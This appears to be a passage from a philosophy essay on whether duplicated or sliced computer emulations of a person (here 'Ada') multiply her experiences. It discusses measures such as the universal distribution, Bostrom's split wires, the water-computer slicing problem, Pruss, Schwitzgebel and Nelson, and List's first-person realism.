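If Ada belongs to infinitely many computations, counting them won't tell her what to expect. We need to give them weights that add up to a finite total. One well-known way to do this is the universal distribution, which gives each program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. This is the chance of getting that program by tossing a coin for each bit. (The programs have to be in a code in which none is the beginning of another, so that the weights never add up to more than 1.) The weight of an experience is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it:

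$$w(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{produces}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Suppose that only two programs continue the emulated Ada's present state. The telephone rings in the first, which is 10 bits long, and stays silent in the second, which is 13 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer.) The two programs' weights are $2^{-10}=1/1024$ and $2^{-13}=1/8192$. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so Ada should be 8/9 confident that she will hear the telephone.

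Finney combines this distribution with a variant of Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption. *Summary of UDASSA* describes a variant in which the random choice is among moments of experience, according to their weights, instead of among observers. The wiki page *UDASSA* credits the idea to Wei Dai, who later abandoned it for an approach based on decision theory.

This gives (c) a precise form. One way to specify a headache is to describe the laws of physics and then say where in the universe to look. If the descriptions that lead to Leeds and Oslo are both $n$ bits long, the total weight is

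$$2^{-n}+2^{-n}=2^{-(n-1)}.$$

Starting the Oslo machine therefore doubles the weight of the headache, which has the same effect as shortening its description by one bit. This is close to Bostrom's answer, but it doesn't require us to say whether there are two headaches or one. It also implies that if a machine's location takes 10 more bits to describe, the headache in that machine has only about a thousandth of the weight, and it's hard to believe that someone's pain matters less because her location takes longer to describe.

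Another problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Standish claims that his version of the measure doesn't depend on which universal machine we choose. The standard result is weaker, because it allows the weights that two machines assign to differ by up to some fixed factor, which might be large. If another machine made Ada's silent program 10 bits long and the ringing one 13, she should be 8/9 confident of silence instead.

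Finally, weights on moments don't determine what someone should expect to experience next. A moment from Ada's breakfast might have a very high weight, but she shouldn't expect to experience it after the headache. To get from (c) to (b), we need a rule for which moments continue her present one. This may be a reason to prefer Marchal's idea of giving weights to histories.

### White rabbits

The biggest difficulty for (b) is that most ways of continuing an experience are chaotic. The dovetailer runs programs in which Ada's telephone rings, but also programs in which it melts or turns into a white rabbit, which we never see happen. If we belong to all the computations that match our present state, a defender of Marchal's view has to explain why the orderly ones have almost all the weight. This is known as the white rabbit problem, and Marchal accepts that his defence of ethics depends on solving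 it.

If we counted the continuations equally, an orderly next moment would be very unlikely. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe the next moment, and only one of the $2^{20}$ possible patterns obeys the usual laws. The chance of an orderly next moment would then be less than one in a million. With infinitely many programs, this fraction isn't even well defined, because it depends on the order in which we list them.

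Weighting by length does much better. A program that follows the usual laws can keep going without any extra instructions. A program that departs from them needs, let's say, 10 extra bits to interrupt the laws and another 20 to spell out a chaotic pattern. Each such program has $2^{-30}$ of the orderly program's weight, and all of them together have about

$$2^{20}\times2^{-30}=2^{-10}.$$

Order is now favoured by about a thousand to one. This isn't enough to explain a lifetime without rabbits, but the numbers are only an illustration, and interrupting the laws could take many more bits.

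However, it isn't clear that Marchal can justify these weights. His dovetailer runs long programs as well as short ones, and comp doesn't imply that the long ones count for less. He tries instead to derive the logic of the measure from what an ideally accurate machine could prove about itself. The result resembles the logic of quantum mechanics in some respects, but he leaves open whether it matches in others, and he doesn't produce any probabilities.

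Mueller (2017) is more optimistic in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*. He starts from the observer's point of view, without assuming any laws or physical world, and claims to prove that a world very much like ours would emerge. He postulates that universal induction, a method of prediction that favours simple patterns, gives the probability of each thing an observer might see next. If that's right, we should expect orderly experience. But this postulate assumes the preference for simplicity that Marchal would have to derive, so the proof can't persuade someone who doubts that experience follows such a rule.

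There is therefore no agreed measure that makes orderly experience likely. Marchal regards the need for one as a strength because it makes comp testable. If the computations don't yield the physics we observe, comp is false. People who think the run in Leeds has its headache because of what the Leeds machine is doing don't face this problem, since they can point to the program on that machine to explain why the simulated telephone doesn't turn into a rabbit.

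### Quantum branches and the number of copies

Marchal says that quantum unpredictability is a special case of first-person indeterminacy if the many-worlds interpretation is correct. Someone who measures a particle would be like the traveller leaving Brussels, because every outcome occurs and each later observer sees only one. This is a problem for people who think identical copies don't count.

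Quantum mechanics gives each branch a number called an amplitude. By the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude's size. Suppose a measurement has two possible outcomes, A with amplitude $\sqrt{2/3}$ and B with amplitude $\sqrt{1/3}$. Experiments would show A about two thirds of the time. If we counted one branch for each outcome, we would wrongly expect A half the time.

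We can get the right answer by imagining a further process that splits the A branch into two, each with amplitude $\sqrt{1/3}$, without the observer noticing. There are now three branches with equal amplitudes. If these are equally likely, the probability of A is 2/3, as the Born rule requires. But the observer has exactly the same experience in both A branches. If identical experiences count only once, we have to merge the two branches, and the probability of A goes back to 1/2. Someone who counts this way therefore can't use this argument for the Born rule.

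They can keep the many-worlds interpretation by treating the weight of a branch as basic instead of as a number of copies. A then has twice the weight of B, however many pieces we divide it into. A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* hopes to explain these weights by the number of ways of specifying an observer's experience within the quantum state of the universe, but doesn't derive them. Even with a derivation, we might not know how to count the headaches in Leeds and Oslo, because the two machines are in the same branch and its amplitude is the same whether we count the runs once or twice.

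## How many instances one machine contains

The runs in Leeds and Oslo are easy to count because the machines are in different cities and share no parts. But Kent's worry about wires still applies within each machine. If we can imagine dividing every wire in the Leeds machine lengthwise, why doesn't that machine already contain two runs, or twenty? Anyone who thinks the number of runs affects how many headaches there are or what Ada should expect needs a rule for telling one run from two.

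### Splitting a wire

Bostrom looks for this rule by turning one computer into two very gradually. He imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a mind and its virtual surroundings, and considers what happens to a single wire:

1. Electrical signals travel along the wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a flat plane that runs the length of the wire and divides it into an upper and a lower half. No current crosses the plane.
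3. An engineer inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

If the engineer does the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate, the result is two complete computers running the same program. The computation does not depend on the strength of the signals, and in the last step the engineer adjusts the power supply so that each computer has the original current and voltage.

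If Duplication is true, there is one stream of experience at the start and there are two at the end. Imagining a plane can't create the second one, and presumably neither can moving apart two halves that already work separately, which leaves step 3. The insulation added in that step changes only what the current would have done in other circumstances, because no current was crossing the plane anyway. Before step 3, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. After step 3 it can't, and if the two halves of the computer received different inputs, each would compute its own result. Bostrom concludes that such dependencies help determine how many minds there are. On this rule, the imaginary halves of an ordinary wire don't count as two wires.

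The philosopher Colin Klein prefers to define implementation by what a machine's parts are disposed to do. Bostrom thinks this gives the same answer, because the halves of the wire have no separate dispositions to conduct or block signals until insulation separates them.

However, this rule is incompatible with Maudlin's principle that experience depends only on physical activity. The activity is the same before and after step 3, so on that principle the insulation can't add a headache. If there are two headaches after the insulation goes in, there were already two before, and also three and three hundred, since we could have imagined more planes. Otherwise, there is still only one. A computationalist who wants to count runs therefore has to consider what idle parts would do.

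### Two kinds of partial doubling

The engineer could spread step 3 out in two ways. One is to insulate one component at a time. Suppose she first replaces each logic gate with a pair of gates whose outputs merge before reaching the next pair. If one gate in a pair came loose, the other would still carry the signal, so this is a single computer with redundant parts. Only the smallest steps of the computation happen twice, and a single gate is much too simple to have experiences.

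She then lengthens the separate stretches until a large part of the simulated brain has two independent sets of circuits for several minutes. Bostrom's test is whether the added circuits would have produced an experience on their own. Suppose the part of Ada's program responsible for the throbbing could produce a throb by itself. Doubling that part for one minute would then add a minute of throbbing, which would be a complete second throb but only part of a second headache.

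Alternatively, the engineer could insert a sheet too thin to stop the current everywhere at once, and gradually thicken it. Bostrom models a leaky sheet as a set of random devices, each of which lets a signal across with probability $P$ at any given time. The sheet makes no difference if $P$ is 1 and insulates perfectly if $P$ is 0. With a high $P$ and devices that switch frequently, signals cross all the time and there is one computer. But in an extraordinarily improbable run, every device might block every signal.

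The two halves would then have worked separately, but only by chance. Bostrom finds it plausible that a system must be somewhat reliable to implement a computation at all. Since reliability comes in degrees, the doubling would too, and it would affect the whole stream of experience equally. He asks whether we should then say there are, for example, 1.78 experiences.

### A computer made of unreliable parts

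Rejecting Duplication doesn't avoid this puzzle, because it also arises for a single machine. An AND gate should output 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Bostrom imagines gates that do the right thing with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 operations all go right is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. Emulating a brain would take far more operations. For a million, the probability is a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros before the first other digit. Still, a run could get lucky and go through exactly the states in Ada's program. Would it produce a headache?

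Bostrom thinks this depends on why the gates are unreliable. Suppose each gate has a perfectly reliable core that a random switch sometimes disables. The machine runs the program if no core is disabled during the lucky run, but only mimics it if some cores are disabled and their gates give the right outputs by chance.

But a gate might have no core or switch, just a basic tendency to be right 99% of the time. All parts of the run are then equally reliable, so we can't say that some produce experience and others don't. In a series of such machines, with gates that range from perfect to completely random, the first machine implements the program and the last doesn't, and it would be arbitrary to choose a point at which the entire headache disappears. Bostrom concludes that a lucky run on a machine in between contains a fraction of a headache, perhaps 0.85 of one. It feels exactly like a whole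 headache, but there is less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

This fraction is separate from the probability of a lucky run. A run of 1,000 operations has a 0.00004 probability of being free of errors, and 0.85 is the amount of experience in a run that is. If the laboratory started a million such runs, about 43 would be free of errors. If each of those contained 0.85 of an experience, together they would contain about 37. Bostrom gives no formula for calculating the fraction.

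It also isn't clear which program the machine should be reliable at running. A gate that is right 99% of the time is a poor AND gate, but it perfectly implements a rule that includes a 1% chance of error. Synapses in a living brain often fail to pass on a signal, so a faithful model of a brain might include randomness in its rules. If so, unreliable parts could implement that model completely, and there would be no reason to expect a fractional headache. Bostrom acknowledges another interpretation, on which it is indeterminate whether the lucky run implements the program. He suggests that fractions could still usefully refine our concept of a mind. A figure like 0.85 would then partly reflect how we chose to refine it.

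If experience can come in fractions, Joe's headache could fade as chips replace his neurons without his being wrong about it. The throbbing would stay just as intense while its quantity fell, so Joe could truthfully complain about it until none was left. This weakens Chalmers's argument against fading, but it gives no reason to think fading would happen. The chips in Chalmers's story are as reliable as the neurons they replace, so something other than reliability would have to reduce the quantity.

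### Slicing a computer made of water

A more recent thought experiment, the slicing problem, creates a second computer at the press of a button. Its inventors describe a machine in which a stream of water represents 1 and the absence of a stream represents 0. In an AND gate, two pipes aim jets at each other above a cup. If both jets are on, they collide and the water falls into the cup, which feeds the output pipe. A single jet shoots past the cup and drains away. Swapping the output and the drain produces an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one jet is on. Combining these gives a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1:

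$$\text{NAND}(a,b)=\text{XOR}(1,\text{AND}(a,b)).$$

NAND gates are enough to build any logical function, so a huge machine of this kind with enough memory could run Ada's program.

The gates have the same shape from front to back, so a thin rigid sheet can slide into the machine and divide every stream into a front half and a back half. A button moves the sheet in and out without changing the amount of water in the machine. While the sheet is in, food colouring added at the front never reaches the back, and each half runs Ada's program by itself.

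If every instance has its own experience, pressing the button creates a second headache and pressing it again removes one. More sheets would make four or eight headaches, until the streams became too thin to work. The inventors call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". Someone could avoid it by saying that identical halves share one headache. But then, as with Kent's pixel, a tiny nudge to one half would create a second headache just as easily. Requiring a larger difference would only move the jump to the change that crosses the threshold. If a second experience emerged gradually instead, we would have to say which half contributed the extra experience, even though each differs equally from the other.

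The inventors conclude that a computationalist must accept either that people can multiply consciousness at will or that the boundaries between minds are ambiguous and perhaps arbitrary.

Multiplying consciousness at will may not be so bad a consequence. The objection to it relies partly on a feeling that the amount of experience should rise and fall with the amount of matter, which computationalists have no reason to share. A machine with narrower pipes can run the same program, so the unsliced machine was using twice as much water as it needed. The sheet also changes what every gate in the machine would do, so the second headache appears for a reason. The reverse is harder to accept. If the laboratory couldn't stop Ada's headache, it could halve the amount of pain by pulling out the sheet, although nobody would feel any relief.

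Sharing has an equally strange consequence. Suppose three people are in slightly different kinds of pain. We could turn three painful experiences into one by making their states identical, even if that made the mildest pain worse.

The inventors are more hopeful about theories that identify consciousness with energy in a physical field, because slicing the machine would then divide the total consciousness instead of doubling it. But on such a theory, a smaller machine running the same program could have less experience, which computationalists deny.

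### Gluing two computers together

The post *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* describes a similar process in reverse. If we print a computer on one flat sheet and its mirror image on another, then stick the sheets together face to face, we get one computer that is twice as thick. If the two thin computers have two experiences, and sticking them together destroys neither, the thick one should have twice as much experience as a thin one.

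The post rejects this conclusion by considering a bet. A coin toss determines whether one thin computer or two will run the simulated person. An experimenter offers each copy a ticket that costs $p$ and pays 1 if there are two computers. Someone who always buys the ticket gains on average

$$\tfrac12(-p)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-p)=1-\tfrac32p,$$

so it's worth paying up to 2/3. Now suppose that the choice is between one thin computer and one double-thick one, with a ticket that pays 1 if the computer is thick. The experimenter sells only one ticket in either case, so the average gain is $\tfrac12-p$ and the most it's worth paying is 1/2. If thickness worked like extra copies, the price would rise to 10/11 for a computer ten times as thick and 1000/1001 for one a thousand times as thick. The post adds that if two people were in a box, they would order two meals, whereas the thick computer orders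 the same meal as the thin one.

Bostrom's rule also implies that the thick computer is a single computer, provided that the corresponding wires touch. But betting doesn't seem to be a good test in general, because it measures how many copies can act separately, and a copy can have a headache without being able to act separately. Suppose we put insulation between the two sheets and connect both to one screen. The experimenter would still sell only one ticket, and the computer would still order only one meal, even though each sheet would now be working by itself.

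### Machines that do everything twice

Some real computers do every calculation twice for reliability. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, point out that if identical runs count separately, a person simulated on one of these computers seems to be two observers. They ask why redundancy added for engineering reasons should matter philosophically. Even an ordinary computer moves many electrons for each operation, so in a sense it also performs each operation many times.

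Bostrom's rule doesn't count the electrons as separate instances, because they don't make up separate circuits. The rule also gives an answer for the double-checking computer, though it is strange that the number of instances seems to depend on when the machine compares its results. If it compares them after every operation and passes on one agreed answer, it doubles only tiny fragments of the computation. If it waits until the ten minutes are over, it has run Ada's program twice.

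Schneider and Olum think that counting identical runs as one observer leads to worse problems. Suppose there are ten groups of 100 identical simulations, and each group bets on a different horse in a ten-horse race. Counted by content, there are ten observers, one of whom will win. After the race, the program makes an unnoticeable change to each of the 100 winning simulations, so that no two are exactly alike. There are now 100 winning observers and nine losing ones. Someone who hasn't yet seen the result should therefore raise her confidence that she has won from 1/10 to 100/109, or about 92%.

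We could try to avoid the jump by counting runs that will later diverge as separate from the start. But then each observer should be 92% confident of winning as soon as she places her bet, as if information had travelled back in time. This is a problem for Marchal's suggestion that the runs in Leeds and Oslo count separately because a telephone will later ring in only one of them. Schneider and Olum conclude that identical runs should always count separately.

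### Pruss's third mind

Counting Leeds and Oslo separately may still not give us two. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalism, the view that a mind is a certain kind of functional system, finds a third mind there. On this view, as on Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, any system with the same organization and history as a conscious mind is also conscious. Pruss's argument, applied to Ada, goes like this:

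1. The machines in Leeds and Oslo both have the right organization, so each contains a mind.
2. We pair every component in Leeds with its counterpart in Oslo and treat the pair as one component.
3. A pair is in state $s$ when both of its members are in state $s$. If they are ever in different states, the pair is broken, and the system it belongs to is dead.
4. The two runs are in lockstep, so no pair ever breaks, and the system of pairs goes through the same history as each machine.
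5. So the system of pairs is a third mind, and it also has a headache.

One might say that a mind can't be part of another mind. If this means that the smaller minds don't exist, only the largest one is left. If it means that the larger mind doesn't exist, then replacing a tiny part of your brain with a tiny conscious person who did the same job would leave you without a mind. Pruss thinks a functionalist has to say that your mind would survive.

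A better reply is that only parts that work independently should count as separate systems, and a pair of independent systems isn't a further one. Pruss answers that the component in Leeds does matter to the pair, since the pair would break if that component alone changed its state. In the original case, though, "broken" is only a label. After a mismatch, both machines would carry on as before, and someone who knew how each worked would know everything about the pair. The pair's broken state makes no difference to what happens next, so it fails Kanai and Ma's test.

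Pruss then gives the broken state real consequences. A man called Black watches both machines and plans to blow them up if any two matching components ever differ. They never do, so he never acts. It seems absurd that he could create another headache just by watching and planning. If a crowd of people each watched one pair of components instead, would the extra mind disappear when one of them fell asleep?

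Black is also a problem for Bostrom, who counts the two halves of his computer as separate because each would carry on by itself if their inputs differed. With Black in the room, neither would, so taken literally, Bostrom's rule implies that Black's presence reduces two headaches to one. Klein's version seems to handle this case better, because the gates in each machine still have their own dispositions to pass or block signals, and Black is an outside threat to them, like a possible power cut. The reply about independence therefore seems to work if we count instances by the dispositions of the parts.

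Pruss has another version that resembles Bostrom's first kind of partial doubling. He gives every chip and wire in an electronic brain a twin, paints one of each pair red and the other blue, and then cuts the soldered joints between red and blue one at a time. No single cut seems to end the original mind, so he infers that it still exists after the last cut, along with a red mind and a blue one. If two minds replace the original, he asks, how many cuts does that take? Bostrom could answer that the cuts double one fragment of experience after another, so no single cut produces a whole second mind.

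Pruss admits that his argument works only for deterministic systems. Suppose that a component changes state with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays as it is. Both members of a pair then change with probability 0.81 and both stay with probability 0.01, which leaves a probability of 0.18 that they end up in different states, so the system of pairs no longer follows the original's rules. The argument still applies to Ada's program, which is deterministic. Pruss concludes that we should abandon standard functionalism, but his examples seem to show only that it needs a rule for what counts as one system.

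### Whether any object runs any program

Without such a rule, the count could be much higher than three. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite computation. A rock on the laboratory's windowsill, for example, passes through a long series of slightly different physical states in ten minutes. We could match the first of these to the first state of Ada's program, the second to the second, and so on. If such a matching were enough to run the program, every rock would contain a headache, and counting runs would be pointless.

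The usual reply is that the dictionary covers only what actually happened. Ada's program also specifies what would have happened if the telephone had rung earlier, and nothing in the rock corresponds to this. Schneider and Olum make it harder to draw the line by starting from a real simulation. They imagine a second computer that, much like Salom's copying device, copies each state of the first instead of calculating it. If the copier has experiences, then perhaps so does a computer that copies the states from a magnetic tape, or even the tape itself. The tape needn't list the states in full. If each state $x_n$ follows from the one before it by a fixed function $f$, so that

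$$x_n=f(x_{n-1}),$$

then the number $n$ is enough to recover $x_n$, and the tape can simply say 1, 2, 3 and so on. With a suitable method of decoding, any set of data can stand for any other.

Excluding the copier would stop this slide at the beginning, but Schneider and Olum doubt that we can. Suppose the second computer copies each state and then also calculates it from its own record of the previous one. The calculation only writes down numbers that are already there. On Kanai and Ma's test, it could still be enough to create an observer, because altering the computer's record of the previous state would change the next state it calculates. If the computer calculated first and copied afterwards, the copying would erase that difference. The difference is a small thing to base an experience on, as is a sheet of insulation in a place where no current would have flowed anyway.

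Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that even when we consider causes, three choices remain open: where a system's boundary lies, which of its features are the inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. The third choice determines whether a gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an AND gate (high means 1) or an OR gate (high means 0). To illustrate the choice of boundary, Percy describes a blind person who types a question into a laptop. A robot reads the screen, does some further calculation and speaks the answer. For the user, the laptop and the robot together are the computer.

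For many purposes we could let the user decide how to interpret a machine, but Percy thinks this can't work for consciousness, because then I could change whether you are conscious by interpreting you differently. He argues that computationalists are therefore under pressure to weaken one of three attractive claims: that computations make a causal difference, that the material doesn't matter, and that only a modest number of things are conscious. He allows that some complex algorithms might let them keep all three, but he doesn't think anyone has specified one.

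Changing what the voltages mean shouldn't affect the count, because it only relabels the same causes. The choice of boundary is a more serious problem, because the machine with its fan, the machine without its fan, and the machine with half its power cable are slightly different objects that each run Ada's program. It would be absurd to count a separate headache for each. We can call them one instance because they share nearly all the parts that matter, but sharing parts is a matter of degree.

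### When there is no definite number

In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that we should stop expecting the number of conscious subjects to be a whole number. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the taste of cake and the warmth of tea for someone having both. The number of subjects could be definite but fractional, or there could be no definite number.

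Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask us to imagine joining two brains, one neural connection at a time, until there is one unified mind. Unless there are no subjects at any stage, or their number never changes, either one connection turns two subjects into one or there are stages in between two subjects and one. A sudden change would mean that a tiny physical difference had a huge mental effect. Anyone who thinks the number of subjects is always whole would also have to say that such a change happens in every possible way of joining two minds, since Schwitzgebel and Nelson need only one exception. Integrated information theory always gives a whole number, but they think it draws implausibly sharp lines.

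A single number may not be the best description of how many subjects a machine contains. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine an artificial mind with a processor in orbit and 200 robots on the ground. If the connections between them are dense enough, there is plausibly one subject, and if they are sparse enough, there are 201. Saying that an intermediate case contains 101 subjects would be misleading, because such a case would have little in common with a crowd of 101 people.

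Many people find it inconceivable that there could be one and a half subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that when we try to imagine two experiences that are only partly unified, we try to have them both in one unified act of imagination, which is contradictory. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of impossibility, but it doesn't show that one and a half subjects are possible. Ada's case is easier because we don't have to imagine a half-unified mind. As the sheet slides into the water computer, the experience on both sides has the same content throughout, and only the number of headaches is unclear.

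Schwitzgebel and Nelson also consider overlapping subjects. If two minds share a million experiences but only one sees a green dot and only the other sees a red dot, we could count them as two, just as $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$ are two sets. But we would then be counting two subjects in something that works almost exactly like one. The same reasoning would justify treating the Leeds machine with its fan and the Leeds machine without it as a single instance.

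Instances are already difficult to count on existing computers. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers clusters of graphics processors that run large language models and often interweave the computations for many conversations. Suppose each computation would produce consciousness if it ran alone. Shiller describes one view on which a cluster can contain many interwoven minds and another on which it contains at most one. He thinks both are coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them. In other work, he defines a stricter relation between a computation and its hardware, which requires dedicated components. Interwoven conversations would not meet this condition, but instances that did would be easier to count.

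*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting basic operations instead of individuals. This avoids questions about identity, but we would still have to work out what the totals mean. The split wire also remains a problem, because doubling each gate in Bostrom's computer doubles the number of gate operations but, on his view, adds no experience until the separate stretches become long enough.

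### Which views can do without a count

Duplication can be defended in a modified form. Two separate machines can still have two headaches, but a defender has to allow for cases between one headache and two, as Bostrom does. Duplication therefore can't provide a definite number of experiences for every machine. Bostrom's ethical argument adapts quite easily, because a laboratory could have a weaker reason not to insert a leaky sheet than not to insert a perfect one.

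The water computer is less of a problem for unification and replication futility, because neither depends on how many instances it contains. Both do need a standard for when two runs are the same, and the horse race shows that an exact standard gives absurd results. With a looser standard, the number of experiences would be indeterminate once the runs start to diverge. Zuboff avoids this problem because he believes in only one subject. But his arguments depend on the premise that an experience is either wholly mine or not mine at all, which Schwitzgebel and Nelson give reason to doubt.

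Views that give experiences a weight need a rule for how much weight a sheet of insulation adds, even though a weight can be any positive number. Weighting by description length, for example, requires a way to decide whether the machine contains one location to describe or two. The problem is worse for the view that a headache exists only if there are *enough* runs. If the number of runs were indeterminate near the threshold, it could be indeterminate whether anyone was in pain, and the answer might depend on how well the wires were insulated.

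An indeterminate count is also awkward for people who think there must always be a definite answer to whether a particular run is Ada. When the sheet is halfway into the water computer, there may be no fact about whether there is one run or two. People who hold this view would have to find an exact point at which one run becomes two, or else say that who Ada is doesn't depend on how the machine is working.

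## Whether being this particular instance is a further fact

Even if we knew there was exactly one run in Leeds and one in Oslo, Ada might feel that the count left something out. The headache she has here and now seems hers in a way that no copy's headache could be. This feeling could reflect a modest claim about uniqueness or a much stronger one.

Every instance is unique in the thin sense that it is a particular event with its own place, time and causal history. Uniqueness in the thick sense also requires a fact about who is having the experience, which even a complete description would leave out.

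Every event has thin uniqueness, in that it is not any other event. The second performance of a symphony is a different event from the first, but the audience still hears music. Likewise, the event in Oslo is different from the one in Leeds, but somebody in Oslo may still have a headache. Even Zuboff can accept this, since he denies only that the two events contain two experiences.

Thin uniqueness also does not show that a copy would be somebody else. Ada's headaches on Monday and Tuesday are different events, but both are hers. So although the Leeds run is a new event, it may still be another event in Ada's life.

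### Two iron spheres

Leeds and Oslo differ in many ways, so we can easily say what makes the machines two rather than one. *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black, 1952) is a dialogue in which A defends the principle that things with all the same properties are the same thing. B asks A to imagine a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across, with the same temperature and colour. Whatever is true of one sphere is true of the other, including its relations, since each is the same distance from a sphere just like itself. If this universe is possible, the principle is false.

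A suggests that the spheres differ because they are in different places. B answers that in this universe the places differ only because different spheres are in them. A suggests that a traveller could name the spheres Castor and Pollux, but a visitor would break the symmetry and so change the universe. A also proposes that one sphere, $a$, has the property of being identical with $a$, which the other lacks. B replies that this means only that $a$ is $a$.

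A complains more than once that nobody could check such a claim, arguing that if things could differ in number alone, B might have twenty hands that look like two. B replies that we can sometimes count things without telling them apart. For instance, when two similar magnetic poles are very close together, we can tell there are two from the field of force they produce.

B challenges A to find a contradiction in the universe of spheres, but doesn't claim to have proved that it is possible. Somebody could instead describe it as one sphere in two places, much as Zuboff describes one experience in two brains. But if B's description is coherent, two things can be distinct without either having a quality the other lacks. B extends the example to a universe with a centre of symmetry, where everything that happens on one side also happens on the other, so that two Napoleons lose two battles of Waterloo.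 We can count two Napoleons without supposing that only one of them has an inner life.

### Haecceity

Some philosophers think that each thing has a haecceity, the property of being that very thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Haecceity*, the idea comes from John Duns Scotus, who distinguished a thing's "thisness" from its "whatness", the qualities it could share with other things. In *Actualism and Thisness*, Adams (1981) gives the example of Jimmy Carter's thisness, which is the property of being identical with Jimmy Carter and differs from the property of being called "Jimmy Carter".

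Philosophers disagree about whether thisness is anything beyond a thing's qualities. In *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, Adams (1979) lists Leibniz, Russell and Ayer among those who thought the world consists of purely qualitative facts, and Scotus, Kant and Peirce among those who disagreed. Adams is inclined to side with Scotus. On this view, there could be a fact about which of Black's spheres is which, even though nobody could state it by describing them.

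Haecceity alone isn't enough for the thick sense of uniqueness. If iron spheres have haecceities, so do chairs and computers, so we can't use haecceity to work out which things have experiences. One person could also, in principle, report another's haecceity. If somebody told Ada that the woman in one room had the property of being Ada and the woman in the next room did not, Ada might still wonder which room she was in.

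### Knowing everything except who you are

The best argument for the thick sense starts from this kind of ignorance. Suppose the laboratory scans Ada while she sleeps. She wakes in a real room, and an emulation of her, which we assume is conscious, wakes in a simulated room that looks identical. Each finds a book that completely describes the world, down to the last particle, including what both women are thinking and feeling. According to the book, one woman is flesh and blood and the other is running on a machine in Leeds.

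The book contained every fact that an outside observer could state, but a woman who read all of it still couldn't tell which of the two she was. If a voice then told her, "You are the one in Leeds", she would learn something, and what she learned seems to be a further fact beyond those in the book.

Some versions of the argument don't involve copying. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world, but neither knows which god he is. List (2022), in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, uses this example along with a question from the philosopher Benj Hellie: out of all the subjects in the world, why is a certain one *me*, the one whose pains I feel? Thomas Nagel noted in 1965 that he could describe the whole world, including Thomas Nagel and all his thoughts, and still leave out the fact that he was Thomas Nagel.

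These versions show that the missing fact, if there is one, isn't unique to originals. Nagel has it even though he has never been copied. The emulated woman learns something when the voice speaks to her, just as the woman in the real room would. So the argument gives Ada no reason to think she has something a conscious copy would lack.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

List thinks that there really are facts of this kind and calls the view first-person realism. A third-person fact, such as the fact that Ada has a headache, is the same from everybody's perspective. A first-person fact, such as "I have a headache", may hold from Ada's perspective and not from yours. List (2024), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that we can't accept all of the following:

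- **First-person realism:** For any conscious subject, there are first-person facts.
- **Non-solipsism:** More than one conscious subject is real.
- **Non-fragmentation:** All the facts that hold in a world can hold together.
- **One world:** Reality consists of a single world.

If both emulated women are conscious when the telephone rings in Oslo, "I hear a telephone" is a fact for the woman in Oslo and "I hear no telephone" is a fact for the woman in Leeds. These first-person facts conflict because they can't both hold from a single perspective. The third-person facts don't conflict, because a woman in Oslo can hear a telephone while a woman in Leeds doesn't.

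The conflict is harder to derive while the runs are in lockstep, because "I have a throbbing headache" then holds from both perspectives. List says that two people's complete conscious states exclude each other because the people are distinct subjects, but Zuboff would deny that the two runs have distinct subjects. We could appeal instead to "I am in Leeds" and "I am in Oslo", which do conflict, but they concern where each woman is, and neither woman can feel the difference.

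Any three of the four claims are consistent, so rejecting any one of them resolves the inconsistency. List doesn't apply these four responses to copies, but they have different consequences for the two runs.

Most philosophers of mind reject first-person realism. They say that "I have a headache", spoken by Ada, and "Ada has a headache" are two ways of stating the same fact. List points out that even standard dualists, who think experience is non-physical, are committed to this. On this view, once we have said what each emulated woman feels, there is no further fact about which of them is me. Whether either woman feels anything is a separate question that depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

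The philosopher Caspar Hare gives up non-solipsism. On his view, many creatures behave and function as sentient beings do, but only one subject's experiences are *present*. At most one of the two runs could then have present experiences, and if one did, no physical difference between them would explain why it was that one. The view doesn't favour originals over copies either, because to a technician who believed it, only the technician's own experiences would be present, and neither Ada's headache nor her copies' headaches would be.

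If we give up non-fragmentation, reality can include both "I hear a telephone" and "I hear no telephone", in fragments that are incompatible with each other. Kit Fine has described a view like this, and the philosopher Martin Lipman leans towards it. It treats two conscious copies equally, but it makes the world incoherent.

List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world. His many-worlds theory has nothing to do with quantum branches. Let $w$ be the complete collection of third-person facts, and let $p$ be a perspective, which supplies whatever we need to fix the facts that hold for one subject. If both runs are conscious, they have two first-person worlds:

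$$\langle w,p_{\text{Leeds}}\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \langle w,p_{\text{Oslo}}\rangle.$$

These agree about every third-person fact. Both are real, but each is present only to its own subject.

A theory of consciousness then has to specify which perspectives can go with which third-person facts. If Chalmers is right that functional organization is enough, and the program in Leeds has the right organization, there is a perspective there. If integrated information theory is right, there is probably no perspective there that includes Ada's headache. List's theory is compatible with both views. He thinks a new first-person world appears whenever a new conscious being comes into existence, and he doesn't require the being to be unique.

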